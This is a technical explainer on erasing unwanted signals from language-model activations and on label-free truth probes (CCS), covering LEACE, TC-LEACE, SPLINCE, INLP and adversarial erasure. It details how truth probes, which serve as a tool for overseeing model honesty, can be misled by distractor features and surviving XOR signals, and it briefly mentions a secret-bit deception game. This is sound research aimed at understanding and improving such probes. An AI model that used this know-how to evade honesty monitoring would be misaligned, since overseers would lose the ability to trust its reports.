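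One of their tests shows that information can remain even when an attacker scores at chance. After erasure with the single four-layer encoder, their neural networks couldn't predict gender, but a Gaussian-kernel classifier still scored around 80%. They then used the functions from Obliviator's second step to reduce the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, which now scored about as well as the kernel classifier. The first networks had failed because the information was hard to learn.

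The evidence for Obliviator's own output is somewhat better. By the end of erasure, a network with five hidden layers did little better than chance even on its own training examples. A flexible network can usually memorise labels, so this suggests that the male and female examples do overlap. It doesn't prove independence, because the method works from a finite sample and replaces the infinite feature list with a few thousand random features, and no theorem guarantees that training will reach the best solution.

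### Reconstruct everything except the signal

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) specifies what a complete eraser would have to achieve. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a code $h'$ of 512 numbers. As in the non-adversarial method of Moyer and colleagues, a decoder reconstructs $h$ from the code and the value of the unwanted signal. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the signal, with no adversary or task labels.

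The two conditions are perfect reconstruction and independence between the code and the signal. Together they are sufficient for what Simai and colleagues call perfect nonlinear guardedness, meaning that the code contains no information about the signal, and that no other signal-free function of the activation retains more information about the activation. Independence gives the first half by definition. The second half follows from

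$$I(h;h')=I(a;h')+I(h;h'\mid a)=0+H(h\mid a)-H(h\mid h',a).$$

The first equality holds because $h'$ is a function of $h$, so knowing $a$ as well as $h$ gives no more information about the code. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, which leaves $H(h\mid a)$, the largest value possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the same maximum for a setting with finitely many possible representations, but cautions that for some data, no eraser may be able to reach it. Simai and colleagues assume that everything else in the activation is independent of the signal. If it isn't, preserving everything else can conflict with erasing the signal.

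These are conditions on the whole population, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on a finite sample will meet them. Their own test showed that it hadn't. On new tweets, they measured the HSIC between codes and race, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how large a value chance alone would produce. If the codes were independent of race, this test should reject independence in about one of 20 samples. It rejected independence in none of the 20 samples with 1,000 tweets each, and in 4 of 20 with 2,000 tweets each. With 5,000, it did so in 13 of 20 on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. A trace of race therefore remained, but it was faint compared with that in unedited BERT representations, for which 1,000 tweets were enough to reject independence every time.

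Classifiers gave similar results. On the biographies, always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time, and three other kinds of classifier scored between 54.3% and 56.8%. On the mention data, where guessing gives 50.1%, a four-layer network scored 52.9% but a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 57.3%. On Llama-3.2-1B's representations of the biographies, the highlighted result still has a gender accuracy of around 63%.

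The method's clearest gain is in preserving useful information. With gender accuracy at about 56% on BERT representations, profession accuracy was about 74%, down from about 80% before erasure. The comparable figures were 56% for unsupervised Obliviator and 61% for the version that uses profession labels. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so a typical run would presumably do a little worse.

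### The token is truth times the correct answer

In the yes/no example, the autoencoder can meet both conditions perfectly and still remove the truth signal from the code. Suppose the activation contains $a$, $t$ and $q$, and the four cases are equally common. The code can be $t$, because the decoder also receives $a$ and can compute $q=at$. But the code can also be $q$, with the decoder computing $t=aq$. Both codes are independent of the token, allow perfect reconstruction and give the same training loss. If training settles on $q$, a truth probe on the code is right 50% of the time.

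The code can't keep both, because $a=tq$. This applies to any eraser, and it holds approximately for imperfect signals too. Suppose one classifier predicts $t$ from the edited activation with accuracy $p_t$, and another predicts $q$ with accuracy $p_q$. Multiplying their predictions gives the wrong token only if exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$\text{accuracy on } a\;\ge\;p_t+p_q-1 .$$

If the edited activation is independent of a balanced token, nothing can predict the token from it with more than 50% accuracy, so $p_t+p_q$ is at most 1.5. If a probe reads truth from such an activation with 95% accuracy, no probe can read the correct answer from it with more than 55% accuracy. The inequality can also be used to check claims of complete erasure. If two linear probes recover truth and the correct answer with 90% accuracy each, the token is recoverable with at least 80% accuracy, even if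 every attacker trained to predict it directly has failed.

The tests on biographies and tweets couldn't have shown this problem. Gender isn't the product of profession and another signal the researchers wanted to keep, so an eraser can in principle remove gender and leave profession intact.

An encoder that keeps only $t$ does satisfy independence, but anyone who knows the correct answers can still recover the token. For example, among questions whose correct answer is "Yes", the true answers are exactly the "Yes" answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives the same construction in abstract form: the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits is independent of each bit, but reveals either one once the other is known. Truth probes can't avoid this conditional leakage, because any activation that contains the truth of the answer has it.

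The argument mostly holds even if the model never represents $q$ as a separate signal, because the activation after the answer usually contains $a$, and $a$ and $t$ together determine $q$. Erasing the token then removes this indirect route to $q$, which may not matter to anyone. A bigger difficulty is that the content of a yes/no question fixes its correct answer. If the edited activation keeps $t$ and still identifies the question as "Is Paris in France?", a classifier trained on geography can recover the token. Strict independence therefore requires removing enough of the question to hide its answer. An attacker trained on a few thousand questions would probably fail to detect this trace on new questions, unless the model had already computed $q$.

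The conflict also remains when the model makes mistakes. The same identity holds if $q$ is instead the answer the model favours and $t$ is whether the given answer matches it. If the model favours no answer, both the conflict and the truth signal disappear.

The position of the probe matters more. If a researcher supplies the answer and the probe reads the activation just before it, the activation can't depend on that answer. It may contain $q$, but it contains neither $a$ nor the truth of the supplied answer, so there is nothing to erase. If the model is about to choose its own answer, the activation can already contain $a$. When the model answers as well as it can, $a$ is the answer it favours, so erasing $a$ also erases the favoured answer.

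Randomly ordered multiple-choice options are an exception. An activation can still encode whether the model's answer is true and that the correct option is Paris without revealing whether the model chose "A" or "B", as long as it no longer encodes the order of the options. With four options in a known order, a trace remains, but it is weaker because if the answer is false and the correct letter is "B", the model could have chosen "A", "C" or "D".

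If a truth probe will read the edited activation directly, the eraser should give up $q$, but without truth labels it cannot tell which of the two to keep. The supervised version of Obliviator could use truth labels to decide, but a nonlinear encoder trained on them can itself compute $t$, as an adversarial map can. Linear erasure avoids the choice by leaving both $t$ and $q$ in place, but it also leaves the nonlinear trace of the token, which a linear truth probe may or may not be able to use.

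## What happens when the unwanted signal is correlated with truth?

If "Yes" answers are true more often than "No" answers, erasing the answer token also removes part of the truth signal. The token can also survive erasure in a less obvious form, called conditional leakage, where a classifier can still tell "Yes" from "No" among answers with the same truth value.

### A correlated yes/no example

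Suppose half the answers are "Yes", and 80% of the "Yes" answers are true but only 20% of the "No" answers are. The activation is $h=(2a,\,t)$, where $a=\pm1$ encodes the token and $t=\pm1$ encodes truth. The correlation between $a$ and $t$ is 0.6, so the best linear estimate of $t$ from the token is $0.6a$.

LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and subtracts that estimate from the second, which leaves $t-0.6a$.

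| Answer | Share of data | Truth coordinate before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True "Yes" | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| False "Yes" | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| True "No" | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| False "No" | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The average score is $0.8\times0.4-0.2\times1.6=0$ for "Yes" and also zero for "No", so the token is linearly guarded. But a true "Yes" always scores 0.4 and a true "No" always scores 1.6, so a threshold at 1 recovers the token perfectly among true answers. A threshold at −1 does the same among false ones. Before the edit, the truth coordinate was 1 for every true answer, whatever the token. LEACE made it depend on the token to equalize the overall averages.

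The truth signal also gets weaker. The gap between a true "Yes" and a false "No" shrinks from 2 to 0.8, and these make up 64% of all pairs of one true and one false answer. The gap between a true "No" and a false "Yes" grows to 3.2, but these make up only 4% of pairs. A threshold of zero still separates true answers from false ones because the example has no noise. With noisy activations, the smaller gap would cause errors.

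*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures this damage as interference, the fraction by which erasing one signal with LEACE reduces a probe's ability to predict another. In the example, the share of the variance in truth that a linear probe can explain falls from 1 to 0.64, so the interference is 0.36. No linear eraser could do better, because any score $s$ that is uncorrelated with the token has the same covariance with $t$ as with $t-0.6a$, which has a variance of only 0.64. More generally, if truth and the token have correlation $\rho$, a linear probe on guarded activations can explain at most $1-\rho^2$ of the variance in truth.

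Interference can exceed this minimum if the model also represents the two signals along overlapping directions. Pont and Garth train a transformation to separate the signals before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.9 points across their datasets and erasers, with similar leakage.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

Haijun He, Fei Li and colleagues prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the conflict in the example is general. Global linear guardedness requires "Yes" and "No" answers to have the same mean activation overall. Task-conditional linear guardedness requires their means to match among true answers and also among false answers. If truth and the token are associated, edited activations can't meet both conditions and still have different means for true and false answers.

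The proof is short. Suppose the conditional version holds, and take any linear score $s$. Its average then depends only on truth, so call it $m_T$ for true answers and $m_F$ for false ones. If a share $\pi_Y$ of "Yes" answers and a share $\pi_N$ of "No" answers are true, then

$$E[s\mid\text{Yes}]-E[s\mid\text{No}]=(\pi_Y-\pi_N)(m_T-m_F).$$

Global guardedness requires the left-hand side to be zero, so either the two shares are equal, meaning truth and the token aren't associated, or the score has the same average for true and false answers. In the example, the original truth coordinate gives $0.6\times2=1.2$. LEACE makes a "No" score higher than a "Yes" of the same truth value by the same amount.

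He and colleagues prove a matching result for complete erasure, which concerns whole distributions rather than averages. If the edited activation is independent of the token but still contains information about truth, the token must remain detectable among answers with the same truth value. So neither nonlinear erasers such as Obliviator nor adversarial training with an ideal adversary can avoid the conflict.

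Conditional leakage can also occur when the labels are uncorrelated. If the token shifts true answers along one direction and false answers along another, LEACE deletes only one direction, so part of the shift remains in at least one group.

Full independence can also reduce accuracy more than linear guardedness does. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier's predictions are independent of a person's group, its error rates for two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of the predicted outcome. In the yes/no example, 80% of "Yes" answers and 20% of "No" answers are true. A probe whose predictions are independent of the token labels the same share of each as true, so its two error rates add up to at least 60%. Its overall accuracy is therefore at most 70%, compared with 80% for a probe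 that uses only the token.

To reach the 70% limit, an encoder could make three in eight of the true "Yes" answers look false and three in eight of the false "No" answers look true. The limit applies to every method that achieves independence, however much information about truth the original activation contains. Zhao and Gordon show that requiring only approximate independence reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

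Simai and colleagues saw a similar loss in synthetic data, where they made one of three wanted signals depend more and more on the signal to be erased. Their eraser kept leakage of the erased signal at chance throughout. The two unrelated signals remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the third became steadily harder to recover as the dependence increased.

### Tests on faces and chest radiographs

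The experiments in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* concern privacy. For example, a hospital might want to share embeddings of its images so that others can detect one disease, but hide other facts about its patients. The researchers measured conditional leakage by giving an attacker the disease label and computing the attacker's AUROC only over pairs of images with the same label. A conditional AUROC of 0.5 means the attacker found nothing beyond what the label reveals.

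The first experiments used CelebA, a collection of face images with 40 yes/no attributes each. In each of 85 pairs of attributes, one was the task and LEACE erased the other from the embeddings of four image models. The average conditional AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900 mostly reflects nonlinear traces. Leakage was much smaller for linear scores, which are what the theorem covers. On embeddings from the model CLIP, logistic regression with access to the task label reached 0.579, or 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

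The damage to the task was also modest, because most of the 85 pairs were only weakly associated, but it was predictable. Under the simplifying assumption that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a gap of $\Delta$ between the task classes becomes $(1-\beta)\Delta$ for pairs that follow the association and $(1+\beta)\Delta$ for pairs that reverse it, where $\beta=\pi_Y-\pi_N$ in the yes/no example. With $\beta=0.6$ and $\Delta=2$, these are the gaps of 0.8 and 3.2. The researchers applied this formula before erasing anything, and it explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs in the loss it was meant to predict.

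The second test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the signal to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so $\beta$ was about 0.77. The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. TC-LEACE is the researchers' alternative to LEACE.

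| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural-network probe for collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear attacker for tube, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Better of linear and neural attackers for tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly weakened the linear probe but still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The probe's performance fell mostly on treated collapsed lungs, as the theory predicts. These cases correspond to the true "Yes" answers in the example, which LEACE pushes towards the false "No" answers. The AUROC for separating treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition dropped from 0.949 to 0.614, while the AUROC for untreated collapsed lungs dropped only from 0.886 to 0.808.

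### Erasing within each truth value

TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) drops the requirement that the overall means be equal. It computes the covariance between the activation and the unwanted signal within each of the two task classes, which gives two directions, and removes them with the smallest possible change to the activations. In the yes/no example, the token changes only the first coordinate among answers with the same truth value, so TC-LEACE replaces $(2a,t)$ with $(1.2t,\,t)$. True and false answers still differ by 2 in the truth coordinate, and the only remaining way to guess the token is through its correlation with truth.

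On the radiographs, this recovered 76% of the linear probe's loss while leaving conditional leakage about the same. To check that the remaining linear leakage wasn't just sampling error, He and colleagues fitted both erasers directly on the embeddings that the hospital would release. After LEACE, a linear attacker that knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage that the theorem makes unavoidable is therefore real, but it was small when measured with a linear attacker.

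TC-LEACE does not provide global guardedness, so a linear classifier can still predict the tube from the diagnosis. It requires both labels for the fitting data, though not for later examples. It can remove two directions where LEACE removes one, and it did very slightly worse than LEACE on the most weakly associated CelebA pairs. Its advantage was clear only in the most strongly associated third of pairs, and over all 85 pairs the advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

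Rare combinations are another problem. Only 170 radiographs showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so each fitting set had about 100 from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. On new patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker scored higher after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). Like LEACE, TC-LEACE doesn't stop nonlinear attackers.

### What changes for a truth probe

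A researcher training a truth probe already knows whether each answer was "Yes" or "No". The concern is whether the probe's score depends on that token. A true "Yes" and a true "No" should receive the same average score. Task-conditional guardedness ensures this on the fitting data, but global guardedness prevents it whenever truth and the token are associated.

The correlation between tubes and collapsed lungs will also last, because doctors will keep using tubes as a treatment, but the link between "Yes" and truth may exist only because of how someone chose the training questions. If so, the probe will have to work on data with a different correlation.

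To show what can go wrong in the example, we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the truth coordinate. We fit a logistic-regression probe on unlimited data from the original mix, then keep the probe and the eraser fixed. The table gives the probe's AUROC for truth on three mixes of new data.

| Edit before training the probe | 80% of "Yes" and 20% of "No" true | 50% and 50% | 20% and 80% |
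|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.876 | 0.762 |
| LEACE | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.956 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Without erasure, the probe is biased towards "Yes" answers because they were usually true in training. LEACE over-corrects, so a probe trained after it is biased against "Yes" answers almost as strongly. The two probes perform about equally well on balanced data. The probe trained after TC-LEACE is unaffected by the token and performs equally well on all three mixes, but this is an ideal case, with separate coordinates for the two signals and no sampling error.

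The last column shows why tests that reverse the training correlation can mislead. von Klinski and colleagues built several datasets of this kind. In one, earlier material in the prompt makes the model more likely to give a false answer than a true one, so truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Such a dataset is good for exposing a probe that follows the cue. But a probe trained after global erasure could do well on it by penalising the cue, so it would also need testing on data with the original correlation.

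The oracle version of LEACE can be used here because the token is known for every example, and it subtracts each answer's own mean activation. When He and colleagues tested an equivalent procedure on the radiographs, it increased conditional leakage. A neural attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP, another medical model. Because the procedure subtracts a different vector for each label, it can add label information to embeddings that previously contained little of it.

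### Preserving the covariance with truth

Another way to limit the damage is to protect the truth signal during erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation). It removes all covariance between the activations and the unwanted signal, leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged, and alters the activations as little as those two conditions allow. It outperformed other erasers on benchmarks that include the occupational biographies.

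In the yes/no example, SPLINCE turns the truth coordinate into

$$\frac{t-0.6a}{0.64},$$

which is LEACE's result multiplied by about 1.56. The average gap between true and false answers had fallen from 2 to 1.28, and this restores it to 2. But the gap between a true "Yes" and a true "No" also grows, from 1.2 to about 1.9. Anyone who retrains a probe can undo the rescaling, so the probe gains nothing from it.

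Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe retrained to its optimum without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. On the radiographs, the AUROCs of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods. SPLINCE can still help if the probe isn't retrained or if training includes regularisation, which is common when activations have thousands of entries. But SPLINCE enforces global guardedness, so the theorem applies to it, and the token's conditional leakage remains.

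### When a classifier decides what to remove

INLP and adversarial training rely on a classifier to identify the unwanted signal, while LEACE does not. Kumar and colleagues argue that this reliance fails when features are correlated, because a classifier trained to predict the token can also use truth. They prove that the classifier can do so even when the token's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

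The reason is again the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples, which training tends to widen. Suppose the activation's first coordinate is 1 for a true "Yes", 3 for a false "Yes", −1 for a false "No" and −3 for a true "No", while the second is $t$. The sign of the first coordinate always gives the token, so a classifier could ignore the second. If it does, the examples nearest the boundary are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where truth and the token agree. Weighting both coordinates equally increases the margin from 1 to about 1.41, so a maximum-margin classifier uses both.

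INLP then deletes the direction $(1,1)$. A true "Yes" and a false "No" both become $(0,0)$, so no truth probe can separate them any more. A false "Yes" becomes $(2,-2)$ and a true "No" becomes $(-2,2)$, so a probe can still read the token perfectly from those answers, even though the projection was meant to remove it.

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the cue, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to use it and erasing it should not have changed their accuracy. On the task of detecting contradictions between sentences, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance at every nonzero correlation between the negation cue and the label. On two tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

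Stopping INLP early doesn't reliably help. Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on a synthetic task where the cue and the label agreed 80% of the time. At the round when accuracy began to drop, changing the cue in the text altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP started.

The adversarial training experiments measured reliance on the cue by how much accuracy fell on examples that broke the correlation. Adversarial training reduced but didn't eliminate this reliance in the contradiction task, and made no significant difference on the tweets. In the synthetic task, a classifier trained in the ordinary way didn't rely on the cue at all, but one trained adversarially did.

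The adversary's accuracy on the contradiction task fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed. An adversary could reach that accuracy from a perfect main classifier's predictions alone, even if the encoder had removed every feature specific to the cue. The same would happen with truth and the answer token. In the 80/20 example, an encoder that outputs only $t$ lets an adversary predict the token correctly 80% of the time, so the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to weaken the truth signal.

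These experiments predate LEACE, which avoids the margin problem because it depends on averages rather than the hardest examples. But when the token is correlated with truth, the averages also mix the two.

### Complete correlation

If every "Yes" answer is true and every "No" answer is false, then $a=t$ and LEACE's second coordinate becomes $t-a=0$. This erases the truth signal, even though it had its own coordinate in the model. Full independence has the same effect. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, a probe's error rates on "Yes" and "No" answers must then add up to at least 1, so it can do no better than call every answer true.

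The alternatives fail in different ways. SPLINCE would have to preserve and remove the same covariance. TC-LEACE removes nothing, because the token doesn't vary among true answers or among false ones. In adversarial training, the main classifier and the adversary predict the same label. If they are equally capable and both optimal, they have the same loss $L$, and the encoder's objective reduces to $(1-\lambda)L$. The encoder then keeps both signals when $\lambda$ is below 1 and erases both when it is above 1.

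Jayabahu's secret-bit game produces such data when researchers fit the probe only on conversations with the ally, where the true answer is always the prescribed one. Those labels cannot distinguish the signal to remove from the signal to keep.

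## Does removing "Yes" and "No" make label-free truth probes work?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a truth probe without truth labels. This avoids the problem of wrong labels, but it also means no labels steer the probe away from nuisance signals. Instead, CCS relies on linear erasure of the answer token. After that step, truth is often, but not always, the strongest signal left.

### Contrast pairs and the two losses

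*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS for cases where people can't reliably judge what is true. CCS completes each yes/no question both ways to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one version is true, and the method needs no label showing which.

A linear probe reads the activation at the end of each version and outputs a probability that the version is true. Writing $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version, training minimises the average over all pairs of

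$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is low. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ and chooses "Yes" if the average is above 0.5.

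The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so their evaluation uses labels once. They also suggest a way to avoid using labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" should give a statement that falls in the false group.

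### Subtracting the group means

The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. A probe that gives every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version a probability of 0 has zero loss, but it has learned only the token. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation $\mu^+$ of the "Yes" versions and the mean $\mu^-$ of the "No" versions, and subtract each from its own group:

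$$\tilde h^+=h^+-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde h^-=h^--\mu^- .$$

Both groups now have a mean of zero. Equal means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, so this subtraction linearly erases the answer token. It is the same edit as the oracle version of LEACE, except that it doesn't add back the overall mean, a difference that a probe's offset can compensate for.

Linear guardedness doesn't require the separate step of rescaling the groups. Burns and colleagues divide each group by a number based on the average length of its activations, and describe this as less essential. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) instead divides by each group's standard deviation. This also removes differences in each coordinate's spread, a nonlinear trace that LEACE leaves in place. But in the balanced yes/no example, each coordinate of the pair $(t,q)$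 already has the same mean and spread for both tokens, so the division doesn't change the pair, which still reveals the token.

As with LEACE, subtracting the means weakens the truth signal if one answer is correct more often than the other. If "Yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, the truth signal has 64% of the variance it would have if the answers were balanced. At 99%, it has only 4%. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, but a researcher without labels can't do that.

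### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six models, including T5, GPT-J and DeBERTa. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the test datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the other five. Asking the models directly, with a threshold that split the answers evenly, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, and a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets.

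They also tried to make the models answer falsely by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But these CCS probes read the part of the network that processes the input. The accuracy of probes on the part that generates the answer fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the false prefix may just have confused UnifiedQA. The test is therefore weak evidence that CCS can find what a model "knows" when the model outputs something else.

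### Any yes/no property can satisfy the losses

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any binary property of the questions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Let $h(x)$ be 1 for any set of questions and 0 for the rest. A probe with $p^+=h(x)$ and $p^-=1-h(x)$ answers "Yes" to exactly the questions in that set. Its consistency loss is zero because $p^+$ and $p^-$ add up to 1, and its confidence loss is zero because one of them is 0.

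Their second theorem applies to probes that output intermediate probabilities. It uses a corrected confidence loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. On any set of questions, replacing $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$ reverses the answers but leaves the loss unchanged. So any probe that follows truth can be turned into one that follows any other property, with the same loss.

The theorems don't establish that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could represent it. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting signals to the prompts and trained 50 probes from different random starting weights. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the same normalised contrast pairs: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between the two versions vary most, and k-means clustering.

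In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the answers instead of "Yes" and "No". Half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On activations from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all fell to about 50% accuracy on the reviews' sentiment. Many of the CCS probes predicted the random word with 100% accuracy, and PCA and k-means also predicted it with high accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

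A more realistic distractor had the same effect. When each prompt stated that an expert called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random, the label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. For a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the effect was as clear.

The result was less consistent when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on company texts, and the rest gave the right one. PCA and k-means remained accurate. Later researchers couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models, so the evidence that implied opinions affect probes is much weaker than the evidence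 that stated ones do.

### How a distractor survives the subtraction

The probe uses "Banana", which appears in both versions of a pair, by reading the exclusive-or of the word and the answer token. A probe that reads only the added word gives both versions the same score, which violates consistency.

Let $d$ be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", independent of the correct answer $q$. Suppose the activation contains the token, the added word, truth, and the product of the token and the word:

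$$h=(a,\;d,\;t,\;2ad).$$

When variables take the values +1 and −1, their product contains the same information as their exclusive-or. The group means are $(1,0,0,0)$ for "Yes" and $(-1,0,0,0)$ for "No", so the normalisation sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Correct answer | Added word | "Yes" version | "No" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Banana | (0, 1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, −1, −2) |
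| Yes | Shed | (0, −1, 1, −2) | (0, −1, −1, 2) |
| No | Banana | (0, 1, −1, 2) | (0, 1, 1, −2) |
| No | Shed | (0, −1, −1, −2) | (0, −1, 1, 2) |

The third and fourth coordinates always have opposite signs in the two versions, so a probe can use either one to satisfy the consistency loss. A probe with a weight of 1 on the third has a total loss of 0.072. The same weight on the fourth gives 0.014, because that coordinate is larger and the probabilities are more extreme. Training therefore favours the fourth, and the resulting probe answers "Yes" whenever the prompt contains "Banana". The same weight on the second coordinate, which contains the word alone, would give a loss of 0.517.

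More thorough erasure of the token wouldn't prevent this. If an eraser kept only the third and fourth coordinates, all four combinations of their values would be equally common after either token, because $q$ and $d$ are independent. The edited activation would then be completely independent of the token, but CCS would still find the distractor.

The truth coordinate survives for the same reason the distractor does. Truth is the product of the token and the correct answer, $t=aq$, so an edit that removed every product involving the token would also remove truth.

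### Do models represent such combinations?

The explanation works only if the activations represent the product $ad$ linearly. That seems plausible for Alice's stated opinion, because the product is +1 when the answer matches her opinion and −1 when it doesn't, and a model could use that match to predict text. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice, rather than a representation of what Alice believes.

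It is harder to see why a model would represent the exclusive-or of "Banana" and "positive". Samuel Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that it would, but reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) that his experiments showed he was wrong. He added "Alice:" or "Bob:" to the start of true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could almost perfectly predict the exclusive-or of the speaker and the negation, even though this feature has no obvious use.

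He then subtracted the separate means of the negated and unnegated statements, which is the CCS normalisation with "not" in place of the answer token. Linear probes could no longer detect negation on its own, but they could still detect the exclusive-or of negation and speaker, and of negation and truth. When he shuffled the model's weights, probes for the exclusive-or of negation and speaker did no better than the 75% that a linear classifier can get from the two features separately. So the exclusive-or seems to result from what the model learned, not just from having thousands of dimensions.

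It is still unclear how common such combinations are. In the comments on the post, another researcher described a tentative attempt to repeat the result using the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but none exceeded 75% on the exclusive-or. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that models compute such combinations because later layers can use them. Other commenters thought the combinations arise by accident, because a model represents one feature slightly differently when another is present.

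Ordinary supervised probes usually don't fail badly when an unrelated feature changes. They might be expected to if a model represents many of these combinations, because the probes could learn the combinations too. The likely reason they don't is that the combinations are represented more weakly than the features they combine. In Marks's data, the speaker and the negation were visible in the first three principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. In the toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a linear classifier could read both an input and the exclusive-or of two inputs, but the exclusive-or needed weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Training that penalises large weights would therefore favour the simple feature.

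CCS doesn't have this protection. Its normalisation removes the signal from the token alone, and its consistency loss rules out any signal that is the same in both versions. The remaining signals depend on both the token and the question. Truth is one of these, but CCS may find another instead.

### How much of the work do contrast pairs do?

In the original experiments, using the top principal component of the differences (PCA) gave an average accuracy of 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. This suggests that most of the performance came from the contrast pairs and the normalisation, not the consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

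Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain the similarity with an identity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be a probe's scores for the two normalised versions, before conversion to probabilities. Both average zero, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=E[X^2]+E[Y^2]-2E[XY].$$

PCA maximises the left-hand side. The first two terms on the right are large when the scores are extreme, as the confidence loss requires, and the last term increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, as the consistency loss requires.

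Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested CCS's confidence and consistency losses together and separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss favoured directions of high variance. Without it, the probe could have a low consistency loss by using a direction in which the activations barely varied, so that both probabilities stayed near 0.5.

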